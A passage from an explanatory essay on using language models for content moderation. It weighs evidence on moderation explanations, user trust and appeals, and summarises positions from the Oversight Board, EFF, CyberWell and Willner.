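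None of these studies assigned explanations at random. Moderators chose when to explain, and communities whose moderators explain their decisions may also be better run in other ways. The result for bots is encouraging for automation, but it doesn't tell us much about rationales generated by a language model. Reddit's moderation bots typically post messages that moderators wrote in advance, so a bot might attach a message to the wrong post but wouldn't make up a rule. A language model writes a new explanation each time and could cite a rule that doesn't exist.

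Molina and Sundar tested trust in AI moderation in *When AI moderates online content* (2022), an experiment with 676 people. Participants trusted AI about as much as human moderators, though this depended on what they associated with machines. They trusted AI more when they could give it feedback, so a feedback button might raise trust even on a platform that ignored the feedback.

Later behaviour is an imperfect measure too. If the forum wrongly removes a post that quotes a slur to report abuse, and sends a convincing explanation, the author may stop reporting abuse in public. Their later posts would stay up, and the forum would count the explanation as a success.

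It would be better to measure whether an explanation helps people to contest the right decisions. A platform could randomly assign different notices, have specialists judge a sample of the removals, and compare how often people appealed. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Notice | Correct removals appealed | Wrong removals appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | 20% | 30% |
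| Persuasive rationale | 10% | 15% |
| Exact rule and the words that broke it | 10% | 50% |

The persuasive rationale halves appeals against both correct and wrong removals, so a platform that counted only total appeals would conclude that users now trusted it more. Only the last notice makes trust better placed, because it leads users to appeal fewer correct removals and more wrong ones.

### What the Oversight Board, EFF and Willner want

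The Oversight Board's support is conditional. In March, its co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that Meta's proposals could bring significant benefits if they live up to their goals. In October, the Board opened an inquiry with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It hopes for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations, less distressing work for reviewers and better moderation in languages with little training data. It worries about bias, invented output and how the systems will handle sarcasm, coded language and crises.

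The Board has called for independent oversight during the transition and for data that would let outsiders assess performance. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so it may be able to answer questions that Meta hasn't answered publicly. Users will benefit from that access only to the extent that the Board can publish its findings.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, gave the inquiry an example of coded language: an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" and a juice-box emoji. The emoji stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. Meta says its new systems understand the meanings of emojis, and posts like this would be a fair test of that claim. CyberWell also wants platforms to enforce rules consistently regardless of an account's follower count, and to apply them to usernames,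 comments and audio as well as posts.

In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, EFF's York and McSherry (2026) accept that automation is permanent and argue that accountability must keep pace with it. They begin with leaked documents about errors in Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content. EFF also helped write the Santa Clara Principles, moderation standards that many civil-society groups support. Under the 2021 version, companies should automate removals only when they have high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process, and users should get notice and a human review on appeal.

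Willner says platforms accepted that classifiers would only roughly approximate human judgment, then built appeals and review teams to catch the mistakes. He calls that infrastructure expensive, slow and increasingly unsustainable. He argues that with a classifier that reads the policy, the people who write the rules can correct a fault themselves by editing the text. His company sells such a classifier, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but he acknowledges that highly subjective rules may not work, that most public benchmarks don't disclose the guidelines their labellers used, and that performance across languages is hard to confirm. Meta's employees say its systems fail to perform well across languages.

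A policy team has good reason to trust a classifier it can correct quickly. Quick correction helps a user less if the classifier has already misjudged their post, because they still need someone to reverse the decision on appeal. The policy team needs appeals too, because it can't rewrite a rule to fix a mistake it doesn't know about. A platform that cut back on appeals because its classifier was easy to correct would lose one of its main ways of finding mistakes.
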